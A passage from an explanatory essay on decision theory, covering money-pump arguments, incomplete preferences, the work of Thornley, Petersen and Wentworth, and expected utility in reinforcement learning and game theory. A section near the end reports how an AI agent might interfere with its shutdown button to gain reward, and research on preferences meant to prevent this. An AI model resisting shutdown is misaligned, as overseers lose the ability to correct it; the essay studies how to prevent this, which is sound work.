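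The example assumes that Bob has no efficient way to compensate Alice. If he could promise her something she valued enough in return for moving to Boston, both might do better than under the couple's plan. The example also depends on treating the couple as a single agent. Garrabrant thinks an individual can reasonably treat their own competing desires the same way, but someone who doesn't think desires have claims to fairness has no reason to follow him.

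*On Money-Pump Arguments* concludes that updatelessness undermines decision-tree separability and with it Gustafsson's whole chain of arguments. This removes a defense of independence but gives no reason to violate the axiom. As a commenter on the 2026 essay pointed out, an updateless agent can still choose its policy by maximizing expected utility. By Dai's own account, the 2009 theory kept expected utility as a temporary answer for uncertainty about mathematics.

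### The 2026 debate

*On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before finding that they could build consistent geometries without it. The essay recommends giving up expected utility for both humans and AI systems. As evidence that independence is too strong, it lists several theories that weaken it, including the rank-dependent theory that Buchak's rule resembles. Thornley objected that economists had proposed some of these to describe how people choose, not how they should, although Buchak defends hers as a standard of rationality. The essay also claimed that sophisticated choosers are safe from money pumps, but its author withdrew the claim after Thornley pointed out that such choosers sometimes pay for things they could have kept for free.

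The essay explains the Allais pattern by arguing that people can bear more risk when the rest of a gamble provides a large safety net. In a sharper objection, a critic in the comments pointed out that this predicts the reverse of what people choose in Allais's original problem. They take the safe option in the first pair, where the common part is an 89% chance of $1 million, and the risky option in the second, where the common part is an 89% chance of nothing.

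The essay's main alternative is ergodicity economics, a program associated with the physicist Ole Peters, which evaluates gambles by how fast an agent's wealth grows over time. Suppose a player gains 50% of their stake when a fair coin lands heads and loses 40% of it when the coin lands tails. If the player stakes everything each round, their average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If the player instead stakes a quarter of their wealth each round, one win and one loss multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, a gain of about 0.6% a round.

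For bets like this, though, maximizing long-run growth means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and that rule satisfies independence. The essay's author replied that under ergodicity economics an agent should ignore risk when gains add instead of multiply, so the ranking of two gambles can depend on what accompanies them. A critic answered that a player with logarithmic utility also nearly ignores risk when the bets are small, and that ignoring it when they are large risks ruin. The critic's argument is stronger, because an agent that risks ruin is a poor example of one that maximizes growth.

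The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether, in a free market of smart AI agents, those that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources. One reply was that the answer depends on how we measure success, since agents that maximize expected resources will do best by that measure and other agents by other measures. In the coin game, for example, the player who stakes everything has the highest average wealth, but the player who stakes a quarter of their wealth almost certainly ends up richer. Both players satisfy independence and differ only in their utility functions, so comparing them can't show whether violating the axiom is a disadvantage.

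## Completeness and agents that leave options unranked

Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. Much of the case for expected utility therefore depends on whether a capable agent must be able to rank every pair of options. An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent between them, which completeness allows, or it may have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

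### Telling a gap from a tie

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley distinguishes indifference from leaving options unranked by making one option slightly better. Someone who cares only about money is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, so one more bill in either pot settles the choice. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may remain undecided when a dollar is added to the egg, even though they would rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone. Indifference can't explain this, because if the egg and the album were exactly as good as each other, anything better than the egg would also be better than the album.

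An agent that has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences, although people sometimes argue otherwise. It can choose arbitrarily between options it leaves unranked, just as it can between options it ranks equally. A single choice doesn't distinguish the two cases, but a pattern of choices can. An agent that always takes the egg and a dollar over the egg alone, but flips a coin between the album and either of these, behaves as though it leaves the album unranked against both.

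A commenter on Thornley's post doubted that an advanced AI would leave options unranked, since it could think harder about which it valued more. This is plausible for some gaps in an agent's ranking. Thornley answered in a later discussion that an agent may also have a gap because there is no correct ranking to discover.

### A pump that doesn't force the agent

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such agents in 1997. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A−. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so it may accept both offers. It then has the egg and is a dollar poorer, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

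Unlike the taxi passenger with cyclic preferences, this agent could refuse either offer without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A, it won't take A−, so it keeps the album.

This is a form of resolute choice, but it avoids the main objection to resolute choice in the Allais case. The Allais player who sticks to the plan after tails has to choose 1B while preferring 1A. The agent with the album has no preference for A− over B, so its past choice decides only what its preferences leave open.

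### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

Thornley proves that this holds generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. If both B and C were worse than A, it would have foreseen this and kept A. So at least one of them is not worse than A.

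The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out the option that the agent preferred. Suppose B is worse than A, so the policy requires C, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so both options are worse than A, which contradicts the previous step. The same reasoning works for longer series of trades.

Chance events cause a difficulty for this policy. Suppose the agent turns down $50 in favor of a ticket with a 90% chance of winning $100. The ticket loses, and then someone offers $49 for it. Keeping the ticket and taking the $49 are both worse than the $50 the agent turned down, so the policy forbids both. When a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley limited the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. The agent can then take the $49. It ends up with less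 than $50 because it was unlucky, which gives it no reason to revise its preferences.

As worded, this amendment removes too much of the policy's protection. A trader could give the agent the album in exchange for the egg, flip a coin that affects nothing, and then offer to trade back the egg minus a dollar. Because the coin flip resolves some uncertainty, the policy no longer protects the agent. The commenter suggested a better repair, in which the agent first eliminates options using its current preferences and applies the original policy only if several remain. The agent then takes the $49 in the first case and keeps the album in the second.

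### Gustafsson's forcing version

In Gustafsson's second pump, the agent's preferences are supposed to compel the loss. The argument starts from decision-tree separability, which implies that taking A− instead of B at the second offer cannot be irrational, because the agent can no longer get A. But going from A to B to A− is irrational as a whole. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, so giving up A must have been irrational. He concludes that an agent should keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between B and A−.

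A pump based on this requirement can make up to four offers to someone who has the egg. Accepting any of them ends the series:

1. The egg minus $1.
2. The egg minus $2.
3. The album.
4. The album minus $1.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg. But refusing the third offer leads to a choice between the egg and the album minus $1, and under the requirement, the agent must take the album. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to the album. Refusing the first offer then leads to a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, so under the requirement, the agent must accept the first offer, paying a dollar for an egg it already has.

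Thornley rejects separability. To predict what AI systems will do, the argument must treat separability as the claim that their choices won't in fact depend on options they can no longer reach. A system that follows Thornley's policy is a counterexample. Once it has refused the egg minus $1, it won't accept the egg minus $2. It may take or refuse the album, and if it refuses, it won't accept the album minus $1. It ends up with either the egg or the album and has paid nothing.

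Another commenter objected to the requirement itself. Suppose you have no preference between an apple and a banana. Under the requirement, you must take the banana now if you would otherwise face a choice between the apple and a slightly worse banana, even if you would almost certainly choose the apple. The tiny risk of ending up with the worse banana could settle the choice if you valued the apple and the banana equally, but not if they are incomparable.

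### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, generalized the policy and proved what it guarantees. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every choice it might face. Among the plans that its current preferences permit, the agent follows any that was not strictly worse than another at an earlier point. As with Thornley's policy, these earlier comparisons only help the agent choose among plans its current preferences permit. The rule excludes swapping the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, because that plan was worse from the start than keeping the egg.

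Petersen calls an agent "invulnerable" if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He shows that agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable in any finite decision problem, including those with chance events. Sophisticated choosers are invulnerable if they combine his rule with a procedure for handling deadlocks. Naive choosers, who pick the best-looking plan afresh at each step, are also invulnerable as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterward. The result follows almost immediately for resolute choosers.

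The theorems require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. They don't require transitivity, so the agent may prefer A to B and B to C while leaving A and C unranked. These results are enough to refute the claim that every agent without a utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies. However, such an agent might still behave as though its preferences were complete, or lose out when it can't foresee the trades it will be offered.

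### Does the agent end up looking complete?

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. An indifferent agent has no reason to object, but an agent with a gap in its preferences can object that the swap would leave it with something worse than what it gave up earlier.

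Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete case, and compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which has no wants and so can't lose anything it wants. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. The agent with the egg has preferences, and it acts on them whenever someone offers it a free extra dollar. Yudkowsky's more serious point was that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money as well as by paying for nothing. Petersen's rule addresses this, but the policy about options already turned down doesn't.

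Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that Thornley's agent has incomplete internal preferences but a memory that makes its choices consistent, so after enough choices it would look from the outside like an agent with complete preferences. Someone else asked whether the agent satisfies completeness whenever it faces the same decision a second time.

Thornley thinks an agent's past choices need not make its preferences complete. An agent that has chosen the egg over the album must afterward refuse the album minus a dollar, but it may still have no preference between the egg and the album, or between the egg and the album plus a dollar. He concedes that a wide enough variety of past choices would make the agent act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

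*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that this process is limited for agents that keep discovering choices they had not foreseen. If the new choices contain no new outcomes, the agent's past decisions never force it to favor one of the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. If they contain new outcomes, some narrowing can occur. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes, such as eggs and albums, and the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class but none across classes. Then, if preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the agent can always choose freely between the best egg and the best album.

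Wentworth objects that an agent using Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences, so the narrowing still happens, only all at once. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will go, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay, because it might go for the water if we put it back at the start.

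Petersen is right that the mule hasn't acquired a preference, but people dealing with a particular AI system may care more about what it does after choosing. Some utility function can always explain a single run, such as one that ranks the final outcome highest. To detect a gap in the system's preferences, an observer needs repeated runs or some way of knowing how it would have responded to other offers.

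One commenter pointed out that an agent that keeps track of every option it has turned down is using memory and other resources that might do more good elsewhere. Thornley's proof doesn't account for this use of resources, and he did not answer the point directly. But ranking every pair of options also takes resources, and another commenter suggested that an intelligent system might leave some pairs unranked for this reason. An agent carrying out a plan also needs to remember only the plan, not every option it rejected.

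### Many utility functions instead of one

Most of expected utility theory can still apply to an agent that leaves some options unranked. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that, without completeness, there can still be a utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the agent strictly prefers A to B. But A can have the higher expected utility without the agent preferring it, because the function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Other functions that fit the agent's preferences equally well may rank those pairs differently.

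Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) therefore used a whole set of functions. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

A ≽ B if and only if EU_u(A) ≥ EU_u(B) for every u in U

Here EU_u is expected utility calculated with the function u. The agent has a gap between two options when the functions rank them differently. Completeness is the special case in which one function is enough.

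Thornley gives an example in which someone choosing a career cares about love and money but has no exact rate of exchange between them. Love might deserve 40% of the weight or 60%, with money getting the rest:

| Career | Love | Money | Value if love gets 40% | Value if love gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

As with the egg and the album, both weightings rank A+ above A but differ in how they rank B against either.

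The result is more complicated when the agent also has to supply its own probabilities. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau removed completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and obtained a set of expected utility functions in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world. At least one member of the set is an ordinary pair of a probability function and a utility function. To make every member such a pair, he had to strengthen the axiom that keeps the value of prizes the same across states.

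If the agent can randomize and the set is finite, a plan that no other plan dominates maximizes some weighted average of the functions, as with Demski's group of people who decide together. So on any one occasion, an agent that avoids dominated plans acts like an expected utility maximizer with particular weights. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, it doesn't have to use the same weights next time.

An agent that leaves some options unranked is not necessarily safer. If more resources would help according to every utility function in its set, the agent will still prefer more resources. A separate question is whether researchers can build learning theory or game theory on sets of utility functions, which is the kind of test Kosoy would use to judge the idea.

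### Committees, vetoes and missed gains

The set of utility functions doesn't determine what the agent should do when the functions disagree. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) suggests that the agent should keep what it has. He pictures the agent as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. If one subagent prefers pepperoni pizza and the other prefers mushroom, they will never agree to swap either pizza for the other. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. His main real-world example is a financial market, where the traders are the subagents and no single utility function describes the market as a whole.

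The committee avoids Chang's pump because it never gives up the egg. But suppose the trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. The committee vetoes the first swap, so it misses the free dollar. Thornley pointed out this "sweetening" case as a weakness of the veto rule.

Wentworth later abandoned his earlier view and credited Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, with changing his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a committee has an incentive to complete its preferences. Their example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

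| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose someone offers to swap their mushroom pizza for anchovy on 100 evenings, and their anchovy pizza for pepperoni on 300 evenings. Because of the vetoes, they eat 100 mushroom pizzas and 300 anchovy pizzas.

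Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third. On average, the 100 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 100 of the 300 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, which leaves 300 anchovy pizzas and 100 pepperoni. David's expected total rises from 1,000 to 1,100 and John's from 500 to 600.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. The small-improvement test detects the same condition. They show that if this condition never holds, the missing preferences can be treated as ties, and a single utility function describes the agent. They conclude that avoiding dominated strategies implies utility maximization after all.

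The contract needs trades that can go both ways. A commenter imagined two people on a desert island and a rescue boat with room for only one. Neither would agree to be left behind, and no later trade could undo a death. Wentworth accepted that the argument is weaker when some trades have no chance of happening, because the agent may then be indifferent to completing its preferences instead of gaining from it.

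Thornley replies that the gain comes from replacing a bad decision rule. His alternative, the Caprice Rule, forbids a series of trades if another available series does at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one. The agent can choose arbitrarily among the rest. In the sweetening case, it must not keep the plain egg, because it could have the egg plus a dollar. A committee that followed this rule would already have made the trades that John and David need a contract to secure.

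### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

Wentworth answered that the Caprice Rule works only if the agent knows which trades it will be offered. Thornley extended the rule by treating uncertain offers as lotteries. Suppose someone with career A could switch to B, and would then have a 50% chance of an opportunity to exchange B for A+, which they would take. Switching therefore gives them an even chance of A+ or B. Its expected value is 5.3 on the first weighting and 5.2 on the second, while keeping A is worth 6 and 4. Keeping A is better on the first weighting and switching is better on the second, so the rule permits either choice.

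A commenter thought that keeping A was still a mistake. If the opportunity comes, switching leads to A+, which is better than A. If it doesn't, switching leads to B, which is no worse than A. Thornley replied that this way of comparing options goes in a circle. Let a coin decide between the following outcomes, where plus and minus signs mark small improvements and losses:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
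|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads, and the agent has no preference between them on tails. By the commenter's reasoning, option 1 is better than option 2. By the same reasoning, option 2 is better than option 3, option 3 is better than option 4, and option 4 is better than option 1. An agent that reasoned this way would have cyclic preferences, so avoiding exploitation can't require reasoning this way.

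Trades that the agent hasn't considered are harder to deal with. Thornley argues that an agent has no reason to change its preferences if it doesn't know it missed a gain. But as Wentworth and Lorell mention, a designer or a training process might detect the losses and change the agent. Thornley grants that training could make preferences complete in this way. Completeness would then result from how developers build AI systems, and they might choose to build them differently.

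Completing the preferences also doesn't always help a short-sighted agent. Suppose it has to choose between A and B in one of two equally likely situations: one where choosing B leads to A+, and one where choosing A leads to B+. Whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or flips a coin, it has an even chance of missing the improved option.

Thornley has made a larger concession about transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. It could then choose C over A, pay a cent to swap C for B, and pay another cent to swap B for A. If it had foreseen these offers, it would have chosen A at the start. But Thornley says he has become less convinced that we should assume such foresight when predicting the behavior of advanced AI, so there may be some reason to expect these systems to have transitive preferences. Petersen's theorems don't settle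 this, because they guarantee invulnerability only in decision problems that the agent understands.

### Why this matters for shutdown

Thornley is interested in preferential gaps because of the problem of designing a useful AI system that lets people turn it off. Suppose a robot that collects coins is indifferent between shutting down today with three coins and shutting down tomorrow with three. It will then prefer shutting down tomorrow with four coins to shutting down today with three, so it has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. If the robot instead has a preferential gap between the two three-coin options, it may still have no preference when the later option includes a fourth coin.

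He therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures with the same shutdown time. In 2025 he proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. The robot would try to collect as many coins as it could before shutdown, whenever that came, but would have no reason to give up coins to change the shutdown time. Its preferences would be incomplete, but expected utility would still guide most of what it did.

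If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable agent might remove these gaps. In his exchange with Petersen, Wentworth agreed that the desired behavior requires a gap that shows up in the agent's choices. The agent must refuse to spend resources to cause or prevent shutdown. But he doubted that the gap would last. Petersen saw no sign in his results that it would disappear, but he had not yet worked out how his rule combines with Thornley's other conditions.

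Thornley himself has identified a weakness, which is that an agent might let its gaps close. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because if those preferences changed, they would later make choices they now consider bad. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album lacks this reason, because if it came to prefer the egg, it would later choose the egg, and it doesn't object to that now. Thornley suggests training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences, but says he would not want to rely on this.

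## The success of theories built on expected utility

Kosoy's main evidence for expected utility is the success of control theory, learning theory and game theory. The strength of this evidence depends on what role expected utility plays in each theory and whether something else could play that role.

### Planning backward from the end

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It shares its central tool with control theory, an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s:

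V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a factory can run a machine hard for a reward of 10 a day, with a 20% chance each day of breaking it for good, or run it gently for 7 a day with no risk. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. On the last day the factory should run the machine hard, so a working machine is then worth 10. With two days left, running it hard is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 17.2 and running it gently is worth 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 16, so the factory should still run it hard. With three days left, the figures are about 22.4 and 22.5, so the factory should run it gently. Each day's calculation uses only one number from the following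 day, the value of a working machine. For a problem with ten states, four actions and twenty steps, working backwards in this way means evaluating 800 combinations of state, action and step, while a search through every policy would have to check 4²⁰⁰ policies.

The method works because, under the independence axiom, an 80% chance of reaching a state counts for 80% of that state's value, whatever happens in the other branches. Under Buchak's risk-weighted rule, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among all the outcomes of the plan, so the best action in a state can depend on branches that are no longer possible. The method also relies on completeness, which lets a single number represent the value of each state. A planner with several utility functions would have to keep a list of undominated possibilities for every state, and the list can grow at each step.

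The equation also needs rewards that add up over time, which none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms implies.

### Randomizing against an opponent

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan to choose at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a penalty taker scores with these chances:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 40% | 100% |
| Kick right | 100% | 70% |

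If the kicker always chooses the same side, the keeper can hold the scoring rate to 40% or 70%, depending on the side. If the kicker goes left one time in three, the rate is 80% whichever way the keeper dives.

This example hardly tests expected utility, although textbooks use ones like it to introduce mixed strategies. It has only two outcomes, so the kicker just needs to prefer a higher chance of scoring. Expected utility becomes important when there are three or more outcomes, because players must compare a good chance of a modest prize with a poor chance of a large one. Expected utility also ensures that if two strategies are equally good replies to an opponent, any mixture of them is just as good. John Nash relied on this in 1950 when he proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

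The economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1990 that Nash's result can fail for players who violate independence by disliking randomization. He also showed how to recover a version of it by treating the probabilities as each player's beliefs about what the others will do. Completeness is easier to give up. In 2005, the economist Sophie Bade characterized the equilibria of games with incomplete preferences using related games in which the preferences are complete. So game theory would be less simple without these axioms, but much of it would survive.

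### AIXI and its prior

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent for unknown environments. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen. It then uses the weighted predictions of the remaining programs to calculate each plan's expected total reward, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest total.

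AIXI's definition needs expected utility, or some similar rule, to combine infinitely many hypotheses that recommend different actions. But no computer can run AIXI, so it succeeds only as a definition, and even as a definition it has a serious weakness. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. In some languages, AIXI gives a high weight to a world in which departing from a certain policy ends reward forever. It then follows that policy for as long as the policy earns enough reward, and never finds out that the danger was imaginary. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is undominated across the class of all computable environments, so being undominated doesn't rule out any policy. Carlsmith raised the same problem for the complete class theorem with the pencil and the gods.

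### A regret bound without a prior

Learning theorists often judge an algorithm by its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best alternative in hindsight. The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, chooses one of N experts in each of T rounds. Every expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1 each round, and the algorithm incurs the loss of the expert it chose.

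Hedge gives each expert a starting weight of 1. It picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to the weights, then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. Experts with high losses therefore lose influence quickly.

To see why this works, let L be the algorithm's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best expert. A standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1 shows that a round with expected loss ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds the total weight is therefore at most N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8). The best expert alone still has a weight of e^(−ηL*), which can't be more than the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

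L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The two terms on the right are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound as small as possible:

L − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and each term is about 53.7, so the expected regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.011 per round. With 100 experts, the bound would be about 152.

This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of losses, even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses them, provided the opponent can't see the current random draw in advance. It assumes no prior over environments, since the equal starting weights don't have to match how likely any expert is to be good. The only probabilities in the bound are those of the algorithm's own random draws. Hedge therefore supports adding up losses and averaging them over known chances, but not the further Bayesian claim that a capable agent must have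 degrees of belief about its environment.

Even the support for averaging is limited. Over 10,000 rounds with small stakes, the actual loss is very likely to be close to the expected loss, with a 99% probability of being less than 152 above it. This gives an agent a good reason to care about averages over many small gambles, but the reason does not apply to a single gamble with enormous stakes.

Low regret also doesn't always mean good performance. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting in any single round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the opponent copies the agent's previous move, an agent that always defects has no regret by Hedge's measure, because cooperating in any round would have done worse against the opponent's move in that round. Yet the agent would have done far better by cooperating throughout. Regret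 bounds for reinforcement learning have to account for this, because an agent's actions in that setting affect what it faces later.

### When a goal can be a reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

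*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks have no reward function of the usual kind, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot visits two rooms and flips either the left or the right switch in each. Its owner wants it to use different switches in the two rooms and doesn't care which goes where. The acceptable policies are left–right and right–left, and the unacceptable ones are left–left and right–right. Each pair of policies uses all four switches once, so the two pairs have the same combined reward, whatever reward the owner assigns to each switch. The acceptable policies therefore can't both get more reward than both unacceptable ones. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has a suitable reward function and construct one if it does.

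The owner can express the robot's task in terms of expected utility by assigning a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the switches differ and 0 to the rest. The difficulty comes from splitting that utility into separate rewards for each step.

Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out when the split is possible in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They add one axiom to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Let t be a single step of experience, such as drinking a coffee, and let A and B be two ways the day might continue. Without discounting, the new axiom requires that a fair coin flip between "t then A" and "B" is exactly as good as one between "t then B" and "A". With a discount factor γ, the odds change from 1:1 to 1:γ, with the larger chance on the option that includes t. In terms of utility, the axiom is

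u(t then A) + γu(B) = u(t then B) + γu(A)

Moving terms across gives u(t then A) − γu(A) = u(t then B) − γu(B). This difference is the same whatever follows t, so we can call it the reward for t, and

u(t then A) = r(t) + γu(A)

The Bellman equation needs this additive structure. Someone who enjoys coffee before a concert but not before a nap violates the axiom, unless we count a nap after coffee as a different experience from an ordinary nap.

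Bowling and colleagues apply their result both to an agent's own desires and to what a designer wants from an agent. They present it as a list of conditions, including completeness, under which the reward hypothesis holds, and neither affirm nor reject the hypothesis outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can therefore encode only goals that leave no room for incomparable or incommensurable values. The paper still credits the hypothesis with starting a research program that led to many of the field's best-known results. However, a research program can succeed with goals that fit a reward function and still reveal little about goals that don't.

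### From many tasks to a model of the world

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, go in the other direction. They take the rewards as given and derive probabilities. Their agent considers contracts, which specify a gain or loss for each possible event, and they impose four conditions:

- The agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
- A contract is acceptable exactly when its reverse is rejectable.
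- Adding acceptable contracts together, or scaling one up or down, gives another acceptable contract.
- A contract that can't lose is acceptable, and one that is certain to lose is not.

Suppose the agent is only just willing to accept a contract that pays 3 if it rains and costs 1 if it stays dry. It then acts as though the chance of rain is 1/4, and the same probability explains its decisions on every other contract about rain. It will accept a contract that pays 4 for rain at the same cost and refuse one that pays 2. In the proof, a flat boundary separates acceptable from unacceptable contracts, and its slope gives the probabilities, much as a separating line gives the prior in the complete class theorem. Sunehag and Hutter extend this to a finite series of decisions by treating a whole policy as one choice. At each point, the agent's preferences can be explained by probabilities for future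 observations, given the history and the actions taken.

Sunehag and Hutter identify the first condition as completeness. Without completeness, if contracts on the boundary count as acceptable, the same geometric argument gives a set of probability distributions. For example, an agent that considers every chance of rain from 20% to 40% possible accepts a contract only if its expected value is at least zero across that whole range. It would refuse both sides of the contract that pays 3 for rain.

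The argument also depends on the agent having a view about every contract. Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent with only one task may not need probabilities. To choose between two companies that sell equally good pizza at the same prices, it only has to judge which is more likely to deliver on time.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2025 by starting from performance. They assume that an agent can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals, and that its chance of achieving each one is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's policy can then estimate the environment's transition probabilities. The estimates improve as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to optimal. The proof applies to environments with finitely many fully visible states, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from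 every state to every other.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts. The agent can aim for at most k openings in 100 attempts, or for more than k. It should aim for more than k when k is small, and for at most k when k is large. The value of k at which it switches is close to 30 and so reveals the probability, just as the point of indifference between an apple and a gamble reveals the utility of the apple. An agent that handles only one-step goals need not have such a model.

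This theorem doesn't rely on preference axioms, and it applies to imperfect agents, but it yields only a model of the environment. The goals come from outside, and the agent doesn't need a single utility function that ranks them. An AI system could have an accurate world model and still have incomplete preferences. The theorem also doesn't justify measuring success by its probability.

### Success and tractability

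Researchers may use expected utility because it makes problems easy to solve. Averages are simple to calculate and let us break a large problem into small ones. If theorists have mostly studied the agents that are easiest to analyze, a long list of results about those agents is weak evidence that other agents would do worse.

Methods other than maximizing expected utility also work. The most common industrial controller, PID, adjusts its output according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers can tune it without a utility function or probabilities. Robust control uses a version of the Bellman equation in which the planner considers a range of transition probabilities and assumes the worst of them at each step. Suppose engineers put the daily chance of a breakdown in the factory at 3%, but can't rule out 10%, and the machine has no fixed end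 date. At 3%, running it hard every day is worth about 79, against 70 for running it gently, so an ordinary planner would run it hard. At 10%, running it hard is worth only about 53, so a robust planner would run it gently. Backward planning still works if the uncertainty about each state is separate from the uncertainty about the others.

Learning theory can also handle several objectives without an exchange rate between them. In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell studied repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. He worked out when a player can steer the average payoff, whatever the opponent does, toward a chosen convex set, such as the set in which every objective reaches some minimum.

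None of this refutes Kosoy's view. She is looking for a useful formalism, and being tractable is part of being useful. Robust control and Blackwell's theorem still use expected values, so they modify expected utility more than they replace it. However, these examples weaken the argument that the theories' success supports all four axioms. Averaging over known chances is what the theories have most in common, while some do without a single prior and others do without a complete ranking.

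### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's own example of a successful challenge to standard theory is infra-Bayesianism, which she and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. It addresses a weakness of AIXI and of Bayesian learning in general. The usual guarantees assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, but the world is too complicated for any agent inside it to model fully. AIXI's hypotheses, for example, include only computable environments, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so they exclude any world that contains another AIXI.

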